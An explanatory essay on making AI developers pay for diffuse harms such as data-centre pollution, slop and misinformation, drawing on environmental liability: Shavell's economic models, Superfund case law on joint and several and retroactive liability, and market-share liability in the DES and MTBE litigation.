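# Making AI Developers Pay for Diffuse Harms: Lessons from Environmental Liability

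## Why do ordinary lawsuits miss harms spread over many people?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. Courts developed its rules largely around accidents with few parties, such as a road collision, where the victim knows who did the damage and has lost enough to make a claim worthwhile. Much pollution does not fit that pattern. Leaded petrol lowered the IQs of a generation of children, but nobody could tie a measurable injury to any one tank of it. *Cognitive Pollution Revisited*, an April 2026 essay, uses this example and extends it to social media and artificial intelligence (AI). A diffuse harm spreads thinly over many people, often appears late, and has many contributors and no single traceable cause. Over the past fifty years, governments have built other ways to make polluters pay for such harms, including cleanup funds and pollution taxes.

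AI now raises the same problem. The data centres that train and run AI models use a great deal of electricity and add to pollution that other people live with. Slop, low-quality AI-generated content produced in bulk, wastes readers' time and makes better material harder to find. AI also makes misinformation cheaper to produce. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content had been as influential as human-written content in some experiments.

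### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most accident suits use the negligence rule. The plaintiff, the person suing, must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than the court considers due, that this breach caused the harm, and that the harm is one the court can compensate. A plaintiff who cannot prove all four loses the case.

Suppose a factory's fumes do $5 of damage to each of 10 million people, or $50 million in total. To prove breach, a plaintiff needs records of the factory's equipment and an expert who can say what a careful operator would have installed. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that these fumes, and not traffic or a neighbour's stove, did the damage. The expert costs thousands of dollars and a successful plaintiff wins only $5, so nobody sues and the factory pays nothing. Even in ordinary suits, according to estimates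 cited in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), the system spends an average of a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim.

A class action, in which one suit covers everybody affected, spreads the cost of lawyers and experts, and $50 million is worth suing over. But it does little to help plaintiffs prove causation. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. Suppose a town would have 100 cases of some cancer anyway, and a factory's emissions add 40 more. Doctors cannot tell which cases the factory caused, so the chance that it caused any one patient's cancer is 40/140, or 29%, and all 140 patients lose. If the factory had added 110 cases instead, the chance would be 52%, all 210 patients could win, and the factory would pay for 100 cancers it did not cause. Shavell warns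 against this overcharging too, because making a firm pay for every cancer in its area could shut down production that society would want to keep.

These failures also change how firms behave. Shavell regards influencing that behaviour as the main reason for having liability, since insurance can compensate victims more cheaply. In his basic model, a firm spends x on care, and an accident doing harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A firm that always pays for the harm it does minimises the same sum, so it chooses the right amount of care. If victims can make it pay only with probability q, it minimises x + q·p(x)·h and spends too little.

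Suppose a $500,000 filter would prevent all $50 million of the factory's damage. Buying it saves the firm money only if q is above 1%, and with claims of $5 each, q is close to zero. The textbook correction is to raise damages to h/q, so that the expected bill is h again. If q were 0.5%, that would mean a $10 billion judgment for $50 million of harm. Few firms could pay that, and few courts seem likely to order it.

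Two changes to the negligence rule help plaintiffs in pollution cases, and Superfund, the US law on old waste sites, uses both. Strict liability makes defendants pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, so plaintiffs don't have to prove breach. It also gives firms a reason to consider that harm when deciding how much to produce, whereas under negligence a careful firm pays nothing for the harm that remains. Joint and several liability lets a plaintiff collect the whole bill from any one responsible party, which must then recover the others' shares itself. Neither change makes a $5 claim worth filing, though, and a plaintiff still has to connect the defendants to the harm.

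### Charging for the harm without a lawsuit

Economists would call the factory's $50 million an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its price leaves out. The factory's customers pay for labour and fuel but not for the damage, so they buy more than they would at the full price. The polluter-pays principle holds that whoever causes pollution should bear the cost of preventing and repairing it. Governments can apply it without waiting for anyone to sue by imposing a corrective charge, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou, equal to the external cost of each extra unit of an activity.

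Whether the firm fits the filter depends on what the government taxes. If the factory makes a million tonnes of cement a year and each tonne does the same damage, the charge comes to $50 a tonne. A tax on tonnes of cement would reduce sales but give the firm no reason to fit the filter, because the bill would be the same with or without it. A tax on the fumes would make the $500,000 filter clearly worth buying. Under either tax, the 10 million people get their $5 back only if the government passes the money on.

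The difficulty is that someone has to estimate the $50 million beforehand. In a paper comparing corrective taxes with liability, Shavell noted that a tax requires the state to estimate expected harm, whereas a court only has to make injurers pay for harm that has occurred. He concluded that society should use liability to the full and add a tax only to cover harms for which nobody sues. When each person loses only $5, almost nobody sues, so the tax would have to cover nearly all of the harm.

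### Lawsuits compared with regulation

The best-known account of when lawsuits work is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984. It compares liability, which applies after harm has happened, with safety regulation, which sets requirements in advance, and identifies four factors that determine which is better.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows about the risk. A firm usually understands its own process better than an official does, and liability lets the firm choose its precautions. That advantage shrinks when only a public body with monitoring equipment can detect the harm. The choice also depends on whether the firm can pay for the harm it causes. A firm with $5 million in assets cannot lose more than $5 million, so it will treat a possible $50 million disaster as if it were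 a tenth of the size. A regulator can still order such a firm, which economists call judgment-proof, to install a filter, and a tax based on expected harm can be paid in instalments that a modest firm can afford.

The chance of escaping suit, q in the factory example, weakens the case for liability whenever harms are small, delayed or hard to trace. Administrative cost can favor liability, because courts spend money only when harm occurs and someone sues, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless firms alike.

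Shavell concluded that liability should be the main tool for ordinary accidents, and direct constraints the main tool for activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that either tool can work better than the other, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers sometimes avoid paying, and that using both is generally better than relying on one.

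### Five tests for a diffuse harm

Five questions help apply Shavell's comparison to a particular harm. Four follow from his conditions. The fifth is legal because, although an economist can assume that the state may impose whichever tool works best, a legislature must work within constitutional limits and, in the United States, federal laws that override state ones.

| Test | Question | What happens if the answer is no |
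|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Can anyone put a reasonable figure on the harm? | Nobody can set the damages or the charge |
| Tracing | Can anyone link the harm to a source, or at least to a group of sources? | The bill reaches no one, or the wrong firms |
| Claimant | Does some person or public body have both the right and a good reason to claim? | The victims keep the loss |
| Ability to pay | Does the payer have enough money or insurance? | The firm takes too little care, and victims or taxpayers cover the rest |
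| Legal authority | Does the law allow the charge? | A court strikes it down |

A harm can pass the measurement test and fail the tracing test. In the cancer town, health statistics can reveal 40 extra cases without showing which patients they are. Cooter and Porat (2005) based a proposal on this difference, observing that an environmental agency can often measure the total damage from pollution much more easily than the damage each polluter does. The claimant test covers much of Shavell's point about administrative cost, because a government that sues once for $50 million spends far less than 10 million people suing for $5 each.

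Limits on who can sue are an obstacle. Private plaintiffs can generally recover only for their own losses, and courts have mostly left claims for damage to things everyone shares, such as clean air, to public authorities.

### Information as a pollutant

Legal scholars were treating the misuse of information as pollution before today's AI systems existed. The law professor James Nehf wrote in 2003 about the costs that data breaches pass on to society. In 2006 Dennis Hirsch asked what privacy law could learn from environmental law and considered an emissions fee for spam email, and in 2015 Michael Froomkin proposed privacy notices modelled on environmental impact statements. Their main concern was the privacy of the people whose data companies collect. Omri Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, credited all three but argued that the larger problem is the harm to everyone else.

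Ben-Shahar's leading example is Facebook. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on Facebook's users and may have used it to aim false political claims at them before the 2016 US election. The users may have been happy with how they voted. Any damage was to the election, and therefore also affected people who had never given Facebook any data. In another of his cases, the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' workouts, and clusters of exercise in remote places revealed the locations of US military sites. Ben-Shahar thinks people tell surveys that they worry about data collection but hand over their data for almost nothing because they fear a public harm that withholding their own data would barely reduce.

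Ben-Shahar argues that private law fails against data harms for the same reasons it failed against factory smoke. Contracts do not help because the people harmed are not parties to them. In tort, which includes negligence, the first problem is proving causation. In 2017, thieves took the financial records of 143 million people from the credit agency Equifax. Someone may misuse a stolen record years later, and by then the same details may have leaked from several other companies, so that no one company is more likely than not to be the source. Victims of data breaches who sued over the increased risk, before any misuse, mostly lost. One federal appeals court held that even the money people spent monitoring their accounts did not count as an injury. Ben-Shahar adds that strict liability would not help, because plaintiffs can often show carelessness but cannot prove harm.

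He therefore borrows three tools from environmental law. The first is to limit quantity through rules about which data firms may collect, for what purpose and for how long. The European Union's data protection regulation already contains some of these rules. He doubts that officials can tell in advance which uses will do harm, and he rejects tradable permits because the danger comes from combining data, which trade would make easier.

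The second tool is a tax on collecting personal data, which could rise with the amount and sensitivity of the data. He calls it perhaps the most promising, but admits that nobody may be able to calculate the correct rate. He argues that even a small tax would make firms ask whether they need the data.

The third is liability for data spills, which a public authority would enforce through a fine equal to the expected harm, backed by compulsory insurance. Ben-Shahar cites an average loss from identity theft of about $1,500 and a likelihood of perhaps 14% to 30% for people whose social security numbers have leaked, which gives $210 to $450 per person. For a breach the size of Equifax's, the fine would be between $30 billion and $64 billion, well above the $16.8 billion he quotes for all US identity fraud in 2018. Some of the people exposed would have suffered identity theft anyway, so a workable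 fine would have to count only the added risk. Causation would still have to be shown without an individual plaintiff, but as a statistical question, which a regulator has a better chance of answering.

Ronen Avraham objected in a 2018 review for Jotwell that data, unlike toxic waste, also does a lot of good, citing search records that help predict flu epidemics. Ben-Shahar replies that ordinary pollutants are useful too (asbestos insulates buildings and slows fires) and that regulators already weigh benefits against costs. He adds that a firm can sell most of the benefits of its database, so it has good reason to produce them, but it earns nothing by preventing harm to strangers. He accepts that some benefits are too widely spread to sell, which would be a reason for a lower tax or even a subsidy. His reply defends taxes better than outright limits, because a firm with a valuable use for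 data can pay a tax and keep using it.

Measuring the harm is the harder problem. Scientists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, with a wide margin of error, but Ben-Shahar asks what cost anyone could put on a distorted presidential election and offers no figure. His small tax is a way to act without one. Among the AI harms, misinformation is the hardest to measure, while a data centre's electricity use is at least metered.

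## How did the US Superfund law make polluters pay for old waste?

It is easier to charge a polluter for a leaking waste dump than to charge an AI developer for a distorted election, because the dump's damage is in one place and contractors can price the repair. The difficulty with old dumps was finding someone to charge. By 1980 many of the firms that had buried chemicals around the United States had closed, sold the land or lost their records, and much of the burying had been legal. In December of that year a lame-duck Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA). Most people call it Superfund, after its $1.6 billion trust fund, raised from industry and general revenue, which lets the government clean up a site first and seek repayment afterwards.

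### From a leak to a bill

A site in Arvin, California, went through most of the steps by which Superfund made polluters pay, and the Supreme Court described its history in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant began distributing farm chemicals there in 1960 and later leased a strip of adjacent land from two railroad companies. For 28 years, pesticides spilled from hoses, leaked from rusting tanks and drained into a pond that was unlined for most of that time. They reached groundwater above a source of drinking water. California's regulators began to investigate in 1983. By 1989 Brown & Bryant was insolvent, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the site on its National Priorities List of the country's worst contaminated sites.

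The EPA can order a liable party to do the work, or do the work itself with money from the fund and sue to get the money back. At Arvin it did both. In 1991 it ordered the railroads to do some of the work, which cost them more than $3 million. The EPA and the state had also spent more than $8 million of public money by 1998, and they sued the railroads and Shell, which had supplied two of the chemicals, to recover it.

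To win such a suit, the government has to show that a hazardous substance escaped from a site or threatened to, that it spent money in response, and that the defendant belongs to one of four classes. Congress listed these in the section headed *Liability*:

- current owners and operators of the site
- those who owned or operated it when the disposal took place
- those who arranged for the disposal, typically factories that paid someone to take their waste away
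- transporters who carried the waste to a site they had chosen

Liability is strict, and the government does not have to show that the defendant's own waste caused the leak. The railroads at Arvin had only leased out some land, but nobody disputed that they were liable as owners.

Shell knew that some pesticide spilled during tanker deliveries, and the government argued that it had therefore arranged for the pesticide's disposal. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an arranger must intend to dispose of something. Shell intended to sell a useful product, and had given its distributors safety manuals and discounts for better equipment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that Shell had switched from 55-gallon drums to bulk deliveries for its own economic benefit and had specified the transfer equipment. Spills had occurred at every delivery. Under the ruling, a supplier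 is not liable merely because it knows that customers will spill some of its product.

Congress allowed few defences. A defendant escapes liability if an act of God, an act of war or a third party was the sole cause of the release, but it can blame a third party only if it took proper care and had no contract with that party in connection with the waste. In 1986 Congress added protection for people who had bought land without reason to know that it was contaminated. Courts have read these defences strictly. In one case summarised in the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), the court held that a landowner could not defend itself by arguing that it was relatively innocent, that it would gain nothing from the cleanup or that its share of the problem was tiny.

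Liability under the Act covers cleanup, damage to natural resources and studies of health effects. It does not cover the medical costs of people living nearby, because the compromise that got the Act through Congress removed a personal-injury provision. A family that fell ill from polluted water would still need to bring an ordinary lawsuit, with the same problems of proof.

### Who has to untangle the waste

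The Act never describes liability as "strict" or "joint and several". The Senate deleted both terms on 24 November 1980, and the House accepted the Senate's wording nine days later. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that the deletion had removed joint and several liability, which he said could impose massive costs on people who had contributed "only minimally (if at all)" to a release.

Companies relied on that speech in *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp.* (1983), a case about a waste treatment plant in Ohio. Judge Carl Rubin gave it little weight because Helms had opposed the bill and its sponsors had explained the deletion differently. The sponsors had taken the standard of liability from the Clean Water Act, which courts already read as imposing strict liability. They had left joint and several liability to the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, so that it would not apply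 automatically where it was unjust. Rubin also insisted on a single federal rule, because otherwise dumpers could move to whichever state had the most lenient courts.

Under the common-law rule that he adopted, a defendant pays only for its own part of the harm if it can prove that there is a reasonable basis for dividing it. Otherwise, each defendant is liable for all of the harm. Uncertainty about who caused what therefore counts against the polluters under Superfund, whereas it defeated the patients in the cancer town of the previous section.

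At Chem-Dyne, 289 generators and transporters had left about 608,000 pounds of waste, some of which had mixed. The government sued only 24 companies. They could not simply divide the bill by weight, because a small amount of a toxic chemical that travels easily through soil can do more damage than a large amount of something else. Rubin did not order the defendants to pay for the whole site at that stage, but he refused to rule it out, and the federal appeals courts followed his approach.

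A herbicide plant in Jacksonville, Arkansas, shows how hard it could be to prove that harm should be divided among polluters. Hercules ran the plant in the 1960s and made the defoliant Agent Orange. A later operator, Vertac, abandoned the site in 1987, leaving nearly 29,000 drums of waste, many of them corroded and leaking, and some contaminated with dioxin. Hercules argued that the soil and groundwater costs should be divided according to how much each company had produced, and its witness put its share at 70.74%. The trial court found no evidence that leaks had risen and fallen with output, since the two companies had handled their waste differently and had different accidents. In *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corporation* (2006), the Eighth Circuit upheld a $119 million judgment against Hercules, twenty-six years after the litigation began.

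Three years later, in the Arvin case, the Supreme Court accepted a much simpler calculation. The railroads owned 19% of the site's surface, Brown & Bryant had leased their land for 45% of the time it was in business, and the chemicals that mattered on that land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The trial judge multiplied the three numbers and got about 6%:

0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.056

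He then increased the result by half to allow for error, which gave 9%. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the two-thirds figure had little support but thought this harmless, because area and time alone would also have given 9%. It also relied on a finding that spills on the railroads' land had contributed no more than 10% of the contamination.

*The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* (Mugdan, 2010) is about that equation. One weakness is that multiplying the fractions treats the whole site as if it had been in use for all 28 years, although the railroads' land was in use for only 13. Counting acre-years instead (0.9 acres for 13 years against 3.8 acres for 28) gives just under 10%. The difference is small here but would grow with a larger parcel. Neither method measures how much anyone spilled.

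The ruling still greatly affected who paid. A 9 per cent share of the $8 million came to $720,000. Brown & Bryant was insolvent and Shell was not liable, so the public had to cover the remaining $7.3 million or so. Rachel Evans, writing soon after the decision, expected it to make cost recovery harder for plaintiffs. It also gives every solvent defendant a reason to argue that it owes only a share of the cost.

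### How solvent firms end up paying for bankrupt ones

An orphan share is the part of a cleanup bill that belongs to parties who are bankrupt, dissolved or impossible to find. Old sites tend to have large orphan shares. Suppose a cleanup costs $100 million and four companies are responsible for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of it. If the first and third are bankrupt, the orphan share is $60 million.

| Party | Share of responsibility | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability |
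|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (bankrupt) | 40% | $0 | $0 |
| Company B | 30% | $30 million | $75 million |
| Company C (bankrupt) | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Company D | 10% | $10 million | $25 million |
| Government | none | $60 million | $0 |

The government pays the $60 million orphan share under several liability, but B and D pay it under joint and several liability. They split it three to one, in proportion to their own shares, so B pays another $45 million and D another $15 million.

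The government can skip this calculation and demand all $100 million from D, the smallest contributor, leaving D to sue B for $75 million in what lawyers call a claim for contribution. D then bears the legal costs and the risk that B goes bankrupt before paying. If that happens, D will have paid for all of the damage despite being responsible for a tenth of it. The three-to-one split is also only a likely result, because the judge in a contribution suit may weigh whatever factors seem fair. At the earlier stage, when a defendant argues that the harm is divisible, the Supreme Court allowed only evidence about who had caused what.

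This arrangement helps a government with few lawyers, which can sue a few companies with money. Those companies then have a strong incentive to search old invoices and delivery records for others who should share the bill. The searching is expensive, though, and accounts for much of what critics dislike about Superfund.

### Charging for what was legal at the time

Congress did not state in the Act that liability for cleanup applies to waste dumped before 1980, but courts inferred that it does. The argument appears most fully in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Olin Corporation* (1997). Olin had run a chemical plant in Alabama since 1951 and had already agreed to pay for cleaning up part of the site. The trial judge raised constitutional objections on his own initiative, and Olin took them up. The judge then dismissed the government's case, partly because he read the Act as covering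 only future disposal. None of the 22 federal courts that had previously addressed the question had read it that way.

The appeals court reversed. It noted that Congress had made people liable if they owned a site "at the time of disposal", which would be strange if the Act covered only later disposal. Congress had also required former owners to report their old sites within 180 days of the Act, or lose their defences. In the same section's provisions on damage to natural resources, it had expressly limited liability for the past, which would have been unnecessary if the whole section applied only to future conduct. The judges added that Congress wanted both to clean up old dumps and to charge those responsible, and that it could not do both without applying the law to past disposal.

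Companies argued that Superfund's retroactive liability violated due process, because the constitutional ban on *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were legal when they did them, covers only criminal law. Courts generally asked only whether Congress had a rational purpose. Some judges doubted that the liability was retroactive. In another decision that the Environmental Law Reporter (1987) summarised, the court reasoned that a defendant pays for the present condition of a site, even if past acts produced it. This reasoning fits a current owner better than a company that sold the land decades ago.

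A case about coal miners' health insurance then cast doubt on whether Congress could impose such retroactive liability. In 1992 Congress passed the Coal Act, which made present and former mining companies pay for the care of retired miners. Eastern Enterprises had left the business in 1965, but the government assigned it more than 1,000 retired miners who had worked for it before 1966, at a cost of between $50 million and $100 million. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five Supreme Court justices found it unconstitutional to make Eastern pay, but for different reasons. Four concluded that the government had taken Eastern's property without compensation. Justice Anthony Kennedy rejected that theory and relied on due process. All five objected that the Act reached back 30 to 50 years, and that it enforced a promise of lifetime care made in the 1970s, after Eastern had left the business.

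Kennedy's opinion left room for Superfund because it distinguished the Coal Act from laws that make a business pay a real, measurable cost it had once avoided, such as the compensation that mining companies owe for black lung disease. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent cited Superfund as an example of Congress imposing retroactive liability on those who had used and benefited from a natural resource. Most courts have since concluded that Eastern Enterprises does not invalidate Superfund. One upheld a bill for a group of dry-cleaning companies because they had dumped the solvents. The Eighth Circuit rejected the Eastern Enterprises argument in 2001 and declined to reconsider when Hercules raised it again.

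Spence (2002), in *The Never Ending Story*, thought this too optimistic. He argued that the five justices, despite their disagreement, all asked whether the company could have foreseen the liability and whether the bill was in proportion to its connection with the problem. Charging a factory that had saved money by dumping waste would easily pass this test, but the Act also allows the EPA to charge people who neither caused the contamination nor gained from it. Spence concluded that whether Superfund is safe from legal challenge depends largely on the EPA's restraint, since a court will look at how the agency has applied the law to the company in front of it. He knew of one state court that had already found a state version of the law deficient.

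### What the money bought

According to estimates in Dixon's *Fixing Superfund* (RAND, 1994), companies and their insurers had spent about $11.3 billion at Superfund sites by the end of 1991. About $7.2 billion went to cleanup and $4.1 billion (36%) to transaction costs, which are the costs of deciding who pays. Transaction costs were 32% of the responsible companies' spending, but 88% of insurers' spending between 1986 and 1989. The insurers' share was higher because companies fought them over whether old policies covered the bills, and the insurers in turn pursued their reinsurers.

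These figures gave Superfund a reputation as a programme for lawyers. But private parties at Superfund sites spent about 56 cents on transactions for every dollar of cleanup, less than Shavell's figure for ordinary lawsuits of a dollar or more for each dollar paid out. Because legal work comes early and construction late, Dixon expected transaction costs to fall eventually to between 23% and 31% of total spending, or 30 to 45 cents per dollar of cleanup. The comparison somewhat understates Superfund's transaction costs, since the figures leave out what the government spent on its own lawyers and investigators. *Superfund*, a 2009 review by the Government Accountability Office, found that litigation had decreased.

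Congress could have avoided much of this by paying for old sites out of taxes. In 1995 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that repealing liability for anything done before 1987 would save private parties $2.4 billion a year and raise federal costs by $1.6 billion a year. The $0.8 billion difference is a rough measure of the cost of using liability at all. It is a third of the private spending, close to RAND's proportion, though the CBO warned that data on private spending were scarce. The CBO also estimated that refunding companies that had already paid would cost up to $6 billion once, which suggests that it is awkward to abandon such a system halfway.

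Cleanup has been slow. By 2024 the EPA had removed more than 450 sites from the priorities list, and more than 1,300 were still on it. Economists have disagreed about how much the work was worth to people living nearby. Greenstone and Gallagher (2008), in *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, compared areas around the first 400 sites chosen for cleanup with areas around 290 that had narrowly missed qualifying. They found that house prices, rents and population changed by about the same amount in both, and judged the local benefits to be well below the average cleanup cost of $43 million. Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2013) used finer data and found that house values did rise, but only close to the sites, which would be easy to miss in an average over a wide area.

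Evidence on health is more favourable. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) used births in five large states between 1989 and 2003 to compare mothers living within 2,000 metres of a site with mothers living 2,000 to 5,000 metres away, before and after cleanup. Before cleanup, living close to a site was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of congenital anomalies. House buyers may not have known about this risk, in which case house prices would understate the benefit of cleanup. All of these studies measure the value of cleaning up a site. Liability changed who paid for the cleanup, but one funded by taxpayers would presumably have done as much good.

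### The case of the small contributor

The tyre company Uniroyal was one of Vertac's customers at the Arkansas plant. In 1978 Vertac ran short of money for ingredients, so Uniroyal supplied enough of one chemical to make 1.3 million pounds of herbicide, which Vertac then shipped back. This herbicide was less than 1% of the plant's lifetime production. The courts treated Uniroyal as an arranger and held it jointly and severally liable for $110.4 million. Uniroyal's share of the cost it split with Hercules was 2.6%, or about $2.9 million. Because Hercules was solvent, Uniroyal had to bear only that share. If Hercules had failed, Uniroyal could have owed the rest as well.

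Industry has objected since the start that the EPA picks companies for their wealth and makes them pay for other people's waste. The usual reply is that somebody has to pay the orphan share, meaning the costs owed by companies that are bankrupt or can't be found, and that otherwise it would fall to taxpayers, who have less connection to the waste than any company on the list. I find this persuasive for a firm that saved money by using a cheap dump. It is less persuasive for a landowner who gained nothing from the dumping, which is the kind of person Spence had in mind.

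Congress responded by giving small contributors ways to limit or avoid liability, without changing the basic rule. Amendments passed in 1986 let the EPA settle early with a party whose waste was minor in both quantity and toxicity. The party pays cash and is then protected from further claims, including contribution claims by the other companies. In 1999 Congress limited the liability of certain recyclers, and in 2002 it exempted many parties who had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material to a site.

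These settlements do not eliminate the orphan share, because a settlement reduces what the remaining parties owe only by the amount the settling party pays. In the four-company example, if D had settled for $15 million, B would have had to pay $85 million instead of $75 million. Republicans in Congress tried through most of the 1990s to go further, first by ending retroactive liability and later by reducing it at particular kinds of site, but failed.

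### What has to be in place before the method works

Superfund ties liability to a physical site. Parties become liable by owning or running the site, or by sending or hauling waste there. The list of responsible parties may be long, as at Chem-Dyne, but it is finite, and old deeds and delivery records can identify most of them.

Superfund liability also depends on a hazardous substance that regulators have already identified. Congress defined these substances partly by reference to lists under other environmental laws and excluded crude oil and petrol, so the Act generally doesn't cover a leaking filling station, however bad the leak. Liability also requires a cleanup that someone can carry out and bill for. Courts have rarely had to put a dollar value on the harm to people living beside contaminated sites such as Arvin and Jacksonville, because the government was claiming back money it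 had spent.

The factory fumes in the previous section meet none of these conditions. There is no site to restore, and the government has spent no money that it could recover. Every car and stove in the region has contributed, so joint and several liability could make one driver pay for a whole city's smog.

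## How can polluters be charged when no one can tell whose pollution did the damage?

Superfund can charge old polluters because deeds and delivery records usually show who used a site, but Judith Sindell had no such records for the drug her mother took. While pregnant with her, Sindell's mother took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed from 1947 to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a malignant tumour. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had in stock. The cancers linked to DES take at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then few families could say whose pills they had bought. Most DES lawsuits were still pending in 1980, but drug companies had won all except two of those already decided because the woman could not name the maker.

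### Paying by share of the market

California already had a rule for cases in which either of two people might have done the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable for the whole injury unless one could clear himself. Sindell's lawyers asked the court to apply the same rule to the makers of DES. Justice Stanley Mosk (1980), in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, refused because both hunters had been in court, whereas only five of the 200 or so DES makers were, and the company that made her mother's pills might not be one of the five. He also rejected the argument that the companies had acted together by relying on each other's tests and copying each other's marketing, since firms in most industries do the same.

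Four of the seven justices agreed on a new rule, market-share liability. A plaintiff who cannot identify the maker, through no fault of her own, can recover damages if she sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then pays the same share of her damages as its share of sales, unless it can prove that it did not make the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after the plaintiff was born.

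Justice Frank Richardson's main objection in dissent was that a company with 15% of sales has to pay a plaintiff even though there is an 85% chance that it had nothing to do with her injury. Mosk's defence depends on there being many plaintiffs. Suppose 1,000 women each lost $1 million. A company with 15% of sales probably injured about 150 of them, causing $150 million of harm. If it pays each of the 1,000 women $150,000, its bill also comes to $150 million, whereas under the ordinary more-likely-than-not test it would pay nothing. Nobody can match a payment to an injury, but the company pays roughly the cost of the harm it caused, which in Shavell's model leads a firm to take the right amount of care.

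Mosk did not say how large a "substantial" share had to be. Sindell claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six other companies had made 90% of the drug. In 1985, the court held in a later case that a single company with 10% of national sales did not have a substantial share.

### Who loses when some makers are missing

Suppose a jury sets a woman's damages at $1 million, and the three companies she sued held 40%, 25% and 15% of the market. The makers of the other 20% have closed or are beyond the court's reach, so she can't collect their $200,000 share from them. In a group of at least 69 DES lawsuits, the California Supreme Court had to decide whether the plaintiffs or the companies they sued should bear this kind of loss.

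In *Brown v. Superior Court*, Mosk (1988) held for a unanimous court that the plaintiff should bear any shortfall in damages. Liability is several only, which means each defendant pays just its own share. For example, if a plaintiff's damages are $1 million and A pays $400,000, B pays $250,000 and C pays $150,000, she recovers $800,000, or 80%.

Her lawyers had proposed two ways of making up the shortfall. Under joint and several liability, she could have collected the whole $1 million from C and left C to pursue the others. Under the second proposal, the court would have scaled the shares up to total 100%, so that A paid $500,000, B $312,500 and C $187,500. Mosk called the second idea ingenious, but either would have made companies pay for pills they had not made, which the rule was meant to avoid. The orphan share therefore falls on the victim, whereas Superfund puts it on solvent polluters.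 The difference is defensible, because a Superfund defendant has some proven link to the site, while a DES maker may have no link at all to the woman suing it.

The court also barred plaintiffs who rely on market share from suing for fraud or breach of warranty. Fraud depends on what a particular company said and knew, which sales figures cannot show.

New York's highest court adopted a version of the rule a year later, in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), when nearly 500 DES cases were pending in the state. Chief Judge Sol Wachtler used national market shares from the start, noting that lawyers in California had spent years trying to work out shares for smaller areas before settling on national figures. Because national shares do not match sales in New York, he could not rely on Mosk's argument that each company would pay for roughly the harm it caused in the state. He argued instead that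 each company should pay for the risk it had created for the public as a whole. On this reasoning, a company still has to pay even if it can prove it did not make a particular woman's pills, because making its tablets distinctive does not make it less to blame for selling DES. Only a company that had never sold the drug for use in pregnancy could escape liability.

Wisconsin had asked juries to assess the risk that each company created. Wachtler considered this the most refined approach but did not want to repeat that assessment for scores of companies in hundreds of cases. Washington presumed that all the defendants had equal market shares and let each prove a smaller one, which increased the shares of those that could not. Courts in Missouri and Iowa rejected claims from plaintiffs who could not identify the maker.

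### Why MTBE qualified and asbestos mostly did not

Methyl tertiary butyl ether (MTBE) is a petrol additive that helps fuel burn more cleanly, but it dissolves easily in water and often travels further underground than the rest of the petrol. New Hampshire sued the oil companies in 2003, and the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *State Prevails on $236 Million MtBE Decision Before the NH Supreme Court* (2015) reports the state's win after a decade of litigation.

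The state supreme court's opinion, which Dellinger, Hacker and colleagues (2016) reprinted in Exxon's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, lists six factors for deciding whether to use market shares:

- whether the product is generic
- whether the harm takes a long time to appear
- whether the plaintiff can find out whose product did it
- how clearly the product causes the harm
- whether something else could have caused it
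- whether there are good enough sales data

The trial judge thought that only the question of delay favoured Exxon, because MTBE spreads quickly. MTBE is the same molecule whoever makes it. Petrol from different companies had mixed at nearly every step between the refinery and the filling station, and the oil companies admitted that MTBE has no chemical signature identifying the refiner.

The jury put the total damage at $816 million and Exxon's share at 28.94%, or $236 million. All the other companies had settled, according to Willams's *US Supreme Court Upholds ExxonMobil Fine* (2015). The court in that headline was actually the state's supreme court. The US Supreme Court later declined to hear Exxon's appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Top Court Rejects Exxon's Appeal of $236M Verdict* (2016).

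Exxon objected that the 28.94% was its share of all petrol supplied in the state, not of petrol containing MTBE. The courts upheld the figure because there was evidence that nearly all petrol in the state contained some MTBE. They also let the jury choose between Exxon's share of refining and its share of supply, reasoning that both reflected the risk it had created.

Courts have been much less willing to use the market-share rule for asbestos. Some types of fibre are more dangerous than others, and pipe insulation releases far more fibre than floor tile does. Suppose two companies each have half of the market, but one company's product releases nine times as much fibre. That company causes about 90% of the harm but would pay only 50% of the damages. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected the rule for asbestos in 1987, while accepting that it made sense for DES. A California appeal court also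 rejected it for asbestos in *Mullen v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc.* (Poché 1988). Another California court allowed it for brake pads in 1992 because the pads all contained the same type of fibre in broadly similar amounts.

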